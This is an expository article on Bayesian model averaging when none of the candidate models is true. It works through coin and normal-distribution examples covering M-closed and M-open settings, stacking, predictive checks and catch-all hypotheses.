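# Averaging over hypotheses when none of the candidates is correct

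## What it means for every candidate to be wrong

Model averaging draws one answer from several competing hypotheses. A person lists the hypotheses, weights each by how probable it seems, and averages what they imply. The standard Bayesian rules for setting the weights rest on the assumption that one hypothesis on the list is true, but people often average even when they do not believe this.

Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive is one such situation. Several published models estimate the date, and a forecaster who fully trusts none of them may still want to combine them. When the research group Epoch AI reviewed these models, its staff weighted each by how trustworthy it seemed relative to the others. The weights did not necessarily reflect the staff's own overall expectations.

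The same difficulty arises when machines learn what a person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot whose owner pushes its arm down because she wants cups carried close to the table. The robot's designers did not include distance to the table among the things she might care about, so every hypothesis the robot has about what she wants is wrong.

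The last case is moral theories. Someone deciding how much to give away may find several theories somewhat plausible, including utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and theories of duties or rights. They may also suspect that none of these is right as philosophers have stated it. Moral anti-realists think there are no moral facts for a theory to match.

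### Models, weights and scores

Suppose we have two hypotheses about a coin of unknown bias, one that it lands heads with chance 0.5 and the other that it does so with chance 0.8. The hypotheses under consideration form the *candidate set*.

A *model* is a rule that gives a probability to every possible observation. Under the 0.8 model, for instance, three heads in a row have probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. A candidate's *prior* is its weight before any data arrive, here 0.5 for each. Its *likelihood* is the probability it gave to the data that did arrive: after three heads, 0.512 for the 0.8 model and 0.125 for the 0.5 model. Its *posterior* is its weight once the data are in, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

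posterior of a candidate = (its prior × its likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all candidates)

After three heads, the 0.8 model has a posterior of about 0.80. The denominator in Bayes' rule sums over only the candidate models, so their posteriors add up to 1 no matter how badly they have all predicted.

A *mixture* is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. With posterior weights of 0.20 and 0.80, the mixture's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.8, or about 0.74. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses this mixture, with posterior probabilities as the weights.

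The *log score* of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the next toss is heads, the forecast of 0.74 scores ln 0.74 = −0.30; if tails, it scores ln 0.26 = −1.35. Higher scores are better, and 0 is perfect. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) gives the two properties that single this score out. It depends only on the probability given to the event that occurred, and a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true distribution.

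*KL divergence* (named after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log score lost per observation by using a given model instead of the true distribution. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, the 0.5 model loses 0.020 per toss and the 0.8 model loses 0.105. Both models are wrong, but the 0.5 model is closer to the truth. Three heads in a row would still put most of the weight on the 0.8 model.

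Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters gives the distribution that produced the data. Jewson notes that the influence of the prior fades as observations accumulate, but the effect of misspecification generally remains.

Whether averaging can help depends on where the truth lies relative to the candidates. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) calls misspecification trivial when a single candidate predicts as well as any mixture, and non-trivial when some mixture predicts better than every candidate alone. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.4, the misspecification is trivial, because the 0.5 model is the best available and any weight on the 0.8 model makes the forecast worse. If the true chance is 0.6, the misspecification is non-trivial, because a mixture with two thirds of the weight on 0.5 and one third on 0.8 gives exactly 0.6, although both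 candidates are wrong.

### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

In their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994), José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three positions a person can be in when comparing models: M-closed, M-complete and M-open, where M stands for the set of candidates.

- In the *M-closed* case, the person believes that one of the candidates is true and does not know which.
- In the *M-complete* case (Bernardo and Smith wrote "M-completed"), the person has a fuller model that is not on the list, and judges the candidates by its light. A weather service might have a detailed simulation of the atmosphere and still want to know which of three simple formulas a pilot should carry.
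- In the *M-open* case, the truth is off the list and the person has no fuller model to fall back on. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, restating the scheme, mentions lack of time or competence as possible reasons.

Taken literally, the M-closed case is rare. In *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, Vehtari and Ojanen (2012) give the example of a computer simulation in which one of the candidates generated the data. They add that BMA has still predicted well in practice, and that it is often reasonable to proceed as if the M-closed view held. In *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013) loosen the definition, counting a problem as M-closed if the error from having the wrong models is negligible compared with the other sources of error.

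Authors disagree about what M-open means. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) applies the term when a true model exists and is known not to be among the candidates, but nobody can write it down because doing so is too difficult or because time, expertise or computing power is short. Clarke and colleagues reserve the term for problems with no true model at all. Their example is the works of Shakespeare, taken as a sequence of letters. Shakespeare generated the sequence, but in their view it makes no sense to model the mechanism. One could still predict the next letter from the earlier ones and do better than guessing.

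The two definitions sort the same problem differently. Clarke and Chanda (2025), in *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data*, class the synthesis of a protein from many interacting inputs as very likely M-complete, since a scientist may be convinced that a model exists without being able to state it. Yao and colleagues' wording would make it M-open. Clarke and Chanda concede that the term has no precise definition and that two people may reasonably disagree about a given data set. A looser usage, as in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), contrasts M-closed with M-open and leaves out M-complete.

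For most purposes, a broad definition is enough: the truth is outside the candidate set, either because nobody can write it down or because it does not exist. Which of the two holds matters when a method comes with a guarantee. KL divergence measures distance from a true distribution, so it is undefined if there is no such distribution, and candidates can then be compared only by their scores on data already seen. Le and Clarke (2016) prove in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* that stacking, which chooses weights by predictive performance, approaches the best Bayesian choice as data accumulate. Their proof covers M-complete problems but does not carry over to problems without a true model, because there is then nothing to converge to.

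Outside the M-closed case, it is also unclear what the weights represent. If a weight is the probability that a candidate is true, and the person is sure that every candidate is false, then every weight should be zero, and the weights cannot add up to 1. Gutiérrez-Peña concludes that assigning probabilities to the models "does not make sense" in either the M-complete or the M-open view. One solution, which Clyde and Iversen (2013) use in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, is to treat predicting with a model as an action, so that the weights define a blend of actions instead of probabilities of truth. Le and Clarke likewise call a prior over such models a "pseudo-belief", the weight one would give a model in advance as a tool for predicting. This seems a fair description of the numbers that Epoch AI's staff gave to timeline models. However, a weight that is not a probability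 of truth cannot be used directly in a calculation that requires one.

### Realizability

Researchers who study learning agents, systems that act in an environment and learn from what follows, call the M-closed assumption *realizability*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines it as the condition that the true environment has at least some probability in the agent's prior. The corresponding phrase in game theory is that the prior contains a "grain of truth".

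The assumption that one candidate is correct is doubtful for an agent that is part of the world, because the agent is smaller than the world and an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent itself. With several agents, the assumption can even contradict itself. Two players of rock-paper-scissors, for example, cannot both predict the other's move and win.

Some guarantees hold even when every candidate is wrong. The probability that a Bayesian mixture gives to a run of data is a sum with one term per candidate, and each term is the candidate's prior times the probability it gave to the data. The sum is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log score can fall short of any candidate's by at most −ln(prior), where the prior is that candidate's. With two coin models at 0.5 each, the shortfall is at most ln 2, about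 0.69, over any number of tosses.

However, the bound only compares the mixture with the best candidate, which may itself be poor. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, the 0.5 model's log score over a thousand tosses is on average 20 points worse than the true model's, and the bound does not limit this loss. Demski and Garrabrant list other possible failures: the posterior can swing back and forth forever, stated probabilities may not match frequencies, estimates of quantities such as the mean can be arbitrarily bad, and inferences about causes may fail. The guarantees are weaker still for actions. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment, predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor whether or not the world is computable, but the existing proofs that it acts well all assume realizability.

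### A running example

Yao and colleagues use a small artificial problem in which these distinctions are easy to check. The data are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. An analyst who does not know this has eight candidates, all normal with variance 1, whose means are the integers from 1 to 8. Each candidate has a prior probability of one eighth.

A useful question to put to each method is how likely the next value is to exceed 5. The true answer is 0.055.

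| Distribution | Chance that the next value exceeds 5 | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (mean 3.4) | 0.055 | 0 |
| Mean 1 | 0.00003 | 2.88 |
| Mean 2 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Mean 3 | 0.023 | 0.08 |
| Mean 4 | 0.159 | 0.18 |
| Mean 5 | 0.500 | 1.28 |
| Mean 6 | 0.841 | 3.38 |
| Mean 7 | 0.977 | 6.48 |
| Mean 8 | 0.999 | 10.58 |

The divergence here is half the squared distance between the candidate's mean and 3.4. Before any data arrive, the equal-weight mixture gives a chance of 0.44, eight times the true value.

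No set of weights can recover the true distribution. Mixing the candidates with means 3 and 4 in weights of 60 and 40 per cent gives the correct mean, 3.4, but the variance is 1.24 instead of 1, and the probability of exceeding 5 is 0.077. The example is M-open for the analyst, though whoever wrote the simulation could state the true model in one line.

### Predicting, acting and stating uncertainty

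People average over hypotheses for different purposes, and a method can work for one and fail for another. Vehtari and Ojanen set out a common framework with a set of available actions, a set of unknown states of the world, a utility for each action in each state, and a belief about the states. The best action has the highest expected utility. Prediction is a special case in which the action is to announce a forecast and the utility is a score such as the log score. Such a score rewards accuracy across the whole range of outcomes, but most practical decisions depend on a small part of that range.

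The candidate with mean 3 is the best predictor on the list, losing only 0.08 per observation, but relying on it can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a precaution costs 4 and prevents a loss of 100 if the next value exceeds 5, so that it is worth buying when the chance of exceeding 5 is above 0.04. The true chance is 0.055, so one should buy it, but anyone relying on this candidate would use 0.023 and decline.

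A mixture can also answer this question correctly but have the wrong mean. With about 76 per cent of the weight on mean 3 and 24 per cent on mean 4, it gives the correct 0.055, but its own mean is 3.24, so it would mislead anyone whose decision depended on the average. Such conflicts have a principled answer in the M-closed case, where one of the candidates is correct. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* cites the classical result that Bayesian inference, given suitable priors and enough computing power, is then the uniquely optimal basis for decisions. This justification no longer holds when every candidate is wrong.

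Misspecification can also make a Bayesian analysis misstate its uncertainty. Such an analysis usually reports a credible interval, a range that holds, say, 95 per cent of the posterior probability. When the model is right and data are plentiful, under standard conditions, these intervals also contain the true parameter in about 95 per cent of repeated samples. Jewson explains that under misspecification the posterior still narrows around the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, so the 95 per cent loses that meaning. In the running example, BMA ends up almost certain of a mean of 3, which is a tolerable forecast, but the near-certainty misrepresents what the analyst knows.

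In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, distinguishes the arrival dates its model produces from its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts. The spread of the model's dates covers uncertainty about the numbers fed into it, but the chance that the model itself is wrong has to be estimated separately.

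## What ordinary Bayesian averaging does with wrong candidates

Bayesian model averaging makes every forecast with the same formula:

chance of an event, given the data = the sum, over all candidates, of (the candidate's posterior × the chance of the event under that candidate, given the data)

The posteriors come from Bayes' rule, as in the coin example. If a candidate has adjustable parameters, the probability it gives to the data depends on their values, so Bayes' rule uses the *marginal likelihood*, which is the average of that probability over all the parameter values, weighted by the analyst's prior for them. The eight candidates in the running example have no adjustable parameters, so their weights are easy to follow.

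### Why one candidate takes all the weight

The two candidates nearest the truth have means of 3 and 4, and they start with equal priors. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of its probabilities under the two candidates. An observed value y therefore adds 3.5 − y to the log odds in favour of mean 3, so values below 3.5 favour mean 3 and higher values favour mean 4. The true mean is 3.4, so each observation adds 0.1 on average.

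This 0.1 is also the difference between the two KL divergences, 0.18 and 0.08. The same relation holds for any pair of candidates, because subtracting one divergence from the other cancels the true distribution's average log score and leaves the average gap between the two candidates' log scores. Each observation adds this gap to the log odds on average, so the log odds grow in proportion to the amount of data and the odds grow exponentially. Fifty observations add 5 on average, which makes the odds about 148 to 1.

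The table shows what BMA gives for samples of different sizes whose average is exactly 3.4. The true chance of exceeding 5 is 0.055.

| Observations | Odds of mean 3 against mean 4 | BMA's chance that the next value exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.129 |
| 12 | 3.3 to 1 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 148 to 1 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.023 |

After twelve observations the forecast is almost exactly right. With more data, the average concentrates on the mean-3 candidate and the forecast becomes too low, settling at 0.023, the probability that candidate gives on its own. The precaution described earlier was worth taking whenever the chance was above 0.04, so an analyst with twelve observations would correctly take it, and an analyst with twenty would wrongly decline it.

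Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior of a wrong model concentrates on the set of parameter values with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This set can contain more than one point, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior concentrates near the points of smallest KL divergence for a much wider class of models.

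### When the second-best candidate wins

The odds of 148 to 1 are the middle of a wide range. After fifty observations the log odds have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 7. In roughly 24 per cent of samples the mean-4 candidate has more weight than its rival. In about 9 per cent it has more than 99 per cent of the weight, and the forecast is then near 0.16, almost three times the true chance. The risk of giving the worse candidate that much weight stays above 1 per cent until the sample reaches about 440 observations.

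Yang and Zhu (2018, *The good, the bad, and the ugly*) investigated this behaviour because of a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer the family trees of species from genetic sequences. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave its preferred tree a posterior probability of 0.9999 based on 739 positions in the sequence. Posteriors of 100 per cent later became so common that biologists usually print only the lower ones. Some of these extreme posteriors must be spurious, since different analyses can support conflicting trees with near certainty.

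Yang and Zhu's simplest demonstration uses a fair coin and two candidates, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The two are equally wrong, but with enough tosses the posterior usually puts almost all the weight on one of them, rather than about half on each, and which one depends on chance. The posterior is between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27 per cent of data sets after a thousand tosses, and in fewer than 1 per cent after a million. Replacing 0.4 with 0.42 makes that candidate the better one, and it eventually gets almost all the weight. After a thousand tosses, however, the 0.6 candidate has a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of data sets.

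The problem arises when the candidates lie on opposite sides of the truth, as means 3 and 4 do. With candidates of 0.4 and 0.42, both on the same side, the better one dominates. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a similar pair of coins to introduce a more serious failure in regression.

Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, point out that when BMA runs continuously on incoming data, early bad luck can also push a good candidate's weight so low that the computer rounds it to zero, after which no later observation can raise it.

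### What the log score still guarantees

BMA does keep the guarantee described earlier, that its total log score falls short of any candidate's by at most −ln(prior). Bayes' rule also gives the exact shortfall, as Waxman and colleagues emphasise, because posterior ÷ prior equals the probability the candidate gave to the data divided by the probability the mixture gave. In terms of log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, this means

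BMA's total log loss − the candidate's total log loss = ln(posterior ÷ prior) ≤ ln(1 ÷ prior)

The last step holds because a posterior probability cannot exceed 1. The bound applies to every possible sequence of data, wherever the data came from, so if any candidate on the list predicts well, the mixture does too. This is why *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) treats BMA as a fundamental technique for predicting well under log loss.

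With eight equally weighted candidates, the bound is ln 8, or about 2.08. Once the candidate with mean 3 has nearly all the weight, BMA's total log loss exceeds that candidate's by almost exactly 2.08, whether the run has a hundred observations or a million.

The bound compares BMA only with single candidates, though, and a mixture of candidates can do much better than any of them. A mixture with 60 per cent on mean 3 and 40 per cent on mean 4 loses 0.011 per observation relative to the truth, against 0.08 for mean 3 alone. Over a thousand observations, BMA would lose about 82 and the fixed mixture about 11. This gap grows with more data, and the bound does not limit it.

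Waxman and colleagues attribute the difference to what each procedure maximises. BMA updates its weights in the same way as Hedge, a known algorithm for finding the weights that maximise the weighted average of the candidates' log scores. That average is highest when all the weight is on the candidate with the best score. Finding the best mixture instead means maximising the log score of the averaged forecast, which can be highest when several candidates share the weight.

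The bound also applies only to log loss. Suppose the analyst faces the same precaution before every new observation. Once BMA has settled on a chance of 0.023, she declines it each time, accepting an expected loss of about 5.5 instead of paying 4. Over a thousand rounds, her expected extra loss is about 1,500. Someone who relied on the mean-4 candidate alone, with its chance of 0.159, would have bought the precaution every time. So the losses from using BMA can exceed those from using a single candidate on its list by an amount that grows without limit, even while BMA's total log loss stays within 2.08 of the best candidate's.

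Guarantees do exist for other losses. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* bounds the total loss of a predictor that acts on a Bayesian mixture, for any loss function with a finite range. The ratio of this loss to that of a predictor informed of the true distribution approaches 1 as the informed predictor's loss grows. But both results assume that the true distribution is in the mixture.

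### Vague priors and duplicate candidates

Two further faults come from how the analyst writes the list, and the first involves candidates with adjustable parameters. Suppose the analyst adds a ninth candidate, a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and gives the mean a vague prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. This candidate can match the truth exactly. After fifty observations averaging 3.4, its probability that the next observation exceeds 5 is about 0.057, which is nearly right.

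The new candidate's marginal likelihood is only 0.73 times that of the mean-3 candidate. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 100 lowers the ratio to 0.077, and widening it to 1,000 lowers the ratio to 0.0077, or odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of the wrong candidate. The new candidate's forecast hardly changes as the prior widens.

The ratio falls because a prior ten times as wide is only a tenth as dense around 3.4, where the parameter values fit the data. The marginal likelihood averages over the whole prior, so it also falls to about a tenth. The lower density cancels out of the candidate's own posterior, because Bayes' rule rescales that posterior to add up to 1. Yao and colleagues describe the same effect for any parameter whose estimate lies well inside a vague prior. An analyst who chooses a prior width of 1,000 instead of 10 to express ignorance probably does not intend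 to penalise the model a hundredfold.

More data do not remove this factor. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that the weights remain sensitive to such priors as the sample grows, whereas estimates within a given model are usually much more robust. If one candidate is clearly closer to the truth, the evidence for it will eventually outweigh the factor. But when candidates predict about equally well, an arbitrary choice of prior can decide which one gets the weight.

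The second fault appears when the list contains the same candidate twice. With equal priors on every entry, a second copy of the mean-4 candidate doubles that hypothesis's weight relative to the others. After fifteen observations averaging 3.4, BMA's probability of exceeding 5 is 0.048 with the original list, 0.065 with one extra copy and 0.117 with nine. Yao and colleagues simulated this test, also with fifteen observations, and found that BMA's predictions got worse as they added copies.

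Duplicating a candidate adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log odds in its favour, about as much as seven average observations take away. A large sample therefore outweighs one duplicate in this example. The effect matters more when data are scarce or the list contains many variants of one idea. As a remedy, the statistician Edward George proposed dilution priors, which give less prior weight to models that closely resemble others on the list. The analyst then has to decide how to measure resemblance, which is easy for exact copies but much harder for models that only share some assumptions.

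### Intervals of the wrong width

The mismatch Jewson describes between the width of a credible interval and the real scatter of the estimate can be large. Suppose an analyst estimates a quantity from repeated measurements and assumes their errors have a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 2. With plentiful data, her 95 per cent credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the average, where n is the number of measurements. The average varies from sample to sample twice as much as she assumes, so the interval contains the right value in only about 67 per cent of samples. If the real standard deviation were 0.5, the interval would contain it in more than 99.9 per cent of samples.

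Collecting more measurements does not improve the coverage. Four times as many would halve both the width of the interval and the scatter of the average, so the coverage would still be 67 per cent.

This is a version of an example in Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, which explains the mismatch. The posterior's width depends on how sharply the model's average log score falls as the parameter moves away from the value closest to the truth in KL divergence. The actual scatter of the estimate depends on both this and how much the real data vary. When the model is wrong, the width and the scatter can differ by any amount, so a nominal 95 per cent interval may contain the closest value almost never or almost always.

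Averaging does not correct the width. Disagreement among the candidates widens BMA's interval while several of them share the weight, but once one candidate has nearly all the weight, BMA gives that candidate's interval.

### Averaging and combining

The usual defence of BMA is that it is often better than the common alternative of selecting one model and ignoring the rest. Steel cites a study of whether capital punishment deters murder, in which reasonable modelling choices gave estimates ranging from 63.6 lives lost to 20.9 lives saved per execution. Reporting only one of the study's 20 models would have hidden nearly all of this disagreement.

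George, whom Steel quotes, argues that averaging improves on a selected model even when every candidate is wrong, because a mixture can come closer to the truth than any of its components. The running example supports this at twelve observations, where BMA gives 0.054 and selecting the leading candidate gives 0.023.

The gain from Bayesian model averaging (BMA) over choosing the most probable model can be small. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, simulated three regression problems in which the true model was not among the candidates, with 100 observations each, and measured the average squared error of the estimated coefficients. BMA's errors were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.54, compared with 0.60, 0.57 and 0.54 for the most probable model. BMA also did better than selection in Yao and colleagues' simulations when the true model was not among the candidates, but the advantage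 disappeared as data accumulated.

In his note *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) explains why the advantage is temporary. He was responding to a comparison in which BMA had done worse than other ways of combining models. He argues that BMA assumes exactly one of the hypotheses produced all the data, and spreads weight across them only because the data cannot yet show which one. He calls this "soft model selection", and the weight concentrates on one hypothesis as evidence arrives.

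Minka's example has three overlapping circles on a plane. A point belongs to the target class if it lies inside at least two of them, and each circle is one hypothesis about where the class is. A vote with equal weights classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) moves its weight to whichever circle fits slightly better than the others, and its accuracy on new points falls as the training set grows. Minka notes that even if two hypotheses had error rates of 20 and 19.99 per cent, BMA would eventually put all the weight on the second.

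George's and Minka's views are compatible on this point. BMA produces a mixture that can beat any single candidate when data are limited. But its weights measure how far the data have separated the candidates, so they match the weights of a good mixture only by coincidence. In the running example, they matched at about twelve observations.

Minka's remedy is to keep the Bayesian method and change the hypotheses. The analyst assumes that some weighted combination of the candidates produced the data, rather than a single candidate, and puts a prior on the weights. In the circles example, the posterior then converges on the equal vote. In the running example, it would converge on the mixture closest to the truth, which loses at most 0.011 per observation.

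That mixture is still wrong, and the posterior over mixtures would not show it. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) observes that a wrong model's effect on the quantities a scientist cares about can range from "non-existent to profound". It concludes that the analyst has to check the model against the data using methods outside Bayesian updating.

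## Testing the candidate set and leaving room for an unlisted hypothesis

Posterior weights compare the candidates only with one another, so a leading candidate can have nearly all the weight and still be bad. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector. She assumes that a dish has a 1 per cent chance of carrying Salmonella if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this result is 0.00032 for a careless kitchen and one in ten billion for a careful one. If she gave the two hypotheses equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule makes her more than 99.9999 per cent certain that the kitchen is careless.

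But even a careless kitchen would give five positives only about once in 3,000 visits. The inspector begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, a possibility not on her list.

### Predictive checks

A predictive check asks whether the real data look like data that the fitted model would produce. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, by Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, credits the approach to the statisticians George Box and Donald Rubin, among others. For a set of candidates it works as follows:

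1. Pick a candidate at random, using the posterior probabilities. If it has adjustable parameters, draw their values from its posterior too.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute a summary of the simulated data, such as the average. This is the *test statistic*.
4. Repeat many times, and record how often the simulated statistic exceeds the real one.

The resulting proportion is the *posterior predictive p-value*. In *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024) read values near 0 or 1 as signs of a poor fit when a mismatch in either direction would matter. The check needs a summary of the data because any particular long sequence is improbable, even under the true model.

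In the running example, the average of n observations has a standard error of 1/√n. The table shows the check for samples that average exactly 3.4, using BMA's weights for the simulations.

| Observations | Distance of 3.4 from the mean-3 candidate, in standard errors | Proportion of simulated averages above 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.00008 |

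With 100 observations, BMA puts almost all the weight on the mean-3 candidate, and the check shows that this candidate could hardly have produced the data. The analyst learns this without having to name a better model. With five observations, the check finds nothing unusual in the data.

A sample of twenty observations also passes the check, although by then BMA's forecast has fallen low enough for the analyst to decline a precaution worth taking. So passing the check does not make a forecast safe to act on. Gelman and Shalizi, borrowing the idea of *severity* from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, count a pass as evidence for a model only if a bad model would probably have failed the test. A conventional 5 per cent test would reject the mean-3 candidate in about 15 per cent of samples of five and about 98 per cent of samples of a hundred.

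The choice of statistic also matters. All eight candidates have the correct variance, so a check on the spread of the data would usually pass at any sample size. Someone deciding about the precaution might prefer to count the values above 5, since the decision depends on how often they occur, but this test is less sensitive. The true distribution gives about six such values in a hundred, and the mean-3 candidate would produce at least six in 2.7 per cent of samples of that size.

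Nold and colleagues warn that the check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. For example, a normal model with an adjustable mean will always reproduce the sample average, so checking the average would be uninformative. The check needs a statistic that the fitting did not already match. They model reading ability among school pupils and run their checks separately within subgroups, where a model that fits well overall may still fail.

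With enough data, almost any model of a social or natural process will fail some check. Gelman and Shalizi say they know their models are false before they start, so they use checks to find out how a model fails and whether the failure affects their conclusions. The household robot described earlier can do something similar by testing whether any of its hypotheses explains a person's correction.

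### Building a larger model

When a check fails, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to expand the model until it includes the old candidates as special cases. One of their own projects estimated how Americans of different incomes vote. The first model gave each state its own baseline but the same income effect. Graphs of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so the researchers let the effect vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. After the 2008 election, they tried to include ethnic groups, found that the second model failed too, and expanded it again.

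In the running example, the obvious expansion is to let the mean be any number instead of an integer from 1 to 8. With a vague prior and 100 observations averaging 3.4, the larger model gives a probability of 0.056 that a new observation exceeds 5, and the true value is 0.055. With five observations and the same average, it gives 0.072.

When this model was a ninth entry on the list, a very wide prior could shift its weight to the other eight entries. That can't happen here because the model replaces the list.

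In *Stacking, pseudo-BMA, and AIC type weights for combining Bayesian predictive distributions*, Vehtari also calls a larger "bridging model" the ideal remedy, but notes that building one can take a lot of thought and computing. He recommends stacking to combine models that analysts have already fitted separately.

Expansion is easiest when the candidates differ in a number that can vary continuously, and much harder when they have little structure in common, as with a moral theory about wellbeing and another about duties. An expanded model can also be wrong. If the true variance were 2, the model with an adjustable mean would still have its variance fixed at 1, and only a check on the spread would reveal the mistake. Gelman and Shalizi add that a model containing everything compatible with prior knowledge would be impossible to work with or interpret.

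### A probability for "something else"

The other approach is to add "none of the above" to the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this *catch-all hypothesis* in 1970 so that a Bayesian could stay open to theories that nobody has yet formulated. He advised against giving it a numerical probability. The equivalent in a moral parliament would be a seat for unlisted theories.

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for every hypothesis, but the catch-all hypothesis "something else" does not have one. It covers every distribution not on the list, and these give the data widely different probabilities. Averaging these probabilities would require a weight for each distribution, including those nobody has thought of.

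One could represent the catch-all hypothesis with a vague distribution. Suppose the analyst in the running example gives the catch-all a prior of 0.1 and divides the other 0.9 equally among the eight candidates. To express ignorance, she makes the catch-all's distribution uniform from 0 to 10, with a density of 0.1.

The catch-all then scores ln 0.1 = −2.30 on each observation. The mean-3 candidate scores −1.50 on average, so the catch-all falls behind by about 0.80 per observation. After ten typical observations it is about 8 behind, and its posterior probability is about 0.0002. With a prior of 0.9 instead of 0.1, its posterior would still be below 2 per cent. A single observation below 0 would reduce its posterior to zero.

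So the analyst becomes almost certain that one of the eight candidates is true, although all eight are false. The analyst included the flat distribution to represent doubt about the list, but under Bayes' rule its weight depends on how well it predicts the data, and it predicts them poorly. It would gain weight only if every listed mean were more than about 1.3 from the true mean. The listed means are 1 apart, so this cannot happen if the true mean is between 1 and 8.

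A more flexible catch-all does better. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the model with an adjustable mean has 28 times the marginal likelihood of the mean-3 candidate after 100 observations. However, this model assumes that the data are normal with variance 1, so it is another candidate and leaves out everything else that might be true.

Gelman and Shalizi also argue that adding a catch-all is more than a minor technical fix, because even if one could calculate its likelihood, including it would generally change the other posteriors substantially.

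de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends giving the catch-all a probability. Someone who receives a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature may reasonably expect something other than a novel or a poetry collection, without being able to say what. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably doubt all the current ones. De Canson adds that it can be just as hard to assign probabilities to ordinary hypotheses, so difficulty alone is no reason to exclude the catch-all.

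These examples show that people can have grounds for assigning a probability to "something else". But a forecaster also needs to know what to expect if "something else" is true, and a history of failed theories gives little basis for predicting whether the next value will exceed 5.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn develop Shimony's idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism, which leaves the catch-all's prior and likelihood unspecified. The *vocal* form of this view gives the catch-all an unspecified prior τ between 0 and 1 and an unknown likelihood, and the listed hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. Every posterior then contains unknown quantities, but these cancel in the ratio of any two listed hypotheses' posteriors. In the running example, the odds of mean 3 against mean 4 after 100 observations are still 22,000 to 1, but the probability that either is true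 is left unspecified.

The *silent* form leaves out the catch-all. Its arithmetic is the same as in ordinary Bayesian averaging, but every probability is conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent form for everyday use and the vocal form when someone proposes a new hypothesis.

The inspector reaches that point when she thinks of contaminated strips, which would make every test positive. She gives this hypothesis the same prior as the other two, as if it had been on the list from the start. The probability of her five results under it is 1, so it is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, whose probability falls from near certainty to about 0.0003 without any new data. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no step that could produce this change.

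The philosopher John Earman worried that if each new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, less and less probability will be left for later theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that this cannot happen while the catch-all's probability has no definite value.

They acknowledge a drawback of their method, which gives only probabilities that are conditional on the truth being on the list. A decision usually needs more than that. If the catch-all currently had a weight of 0.1 and the mean-3 candidate had the rest, the chance of exceeding 5 could be anything from 0.02 to 0.12, depending on what the catch-all predicts. The precaution is worth buying if the chance is above 0.04, so this range does not settle whether to buy it.

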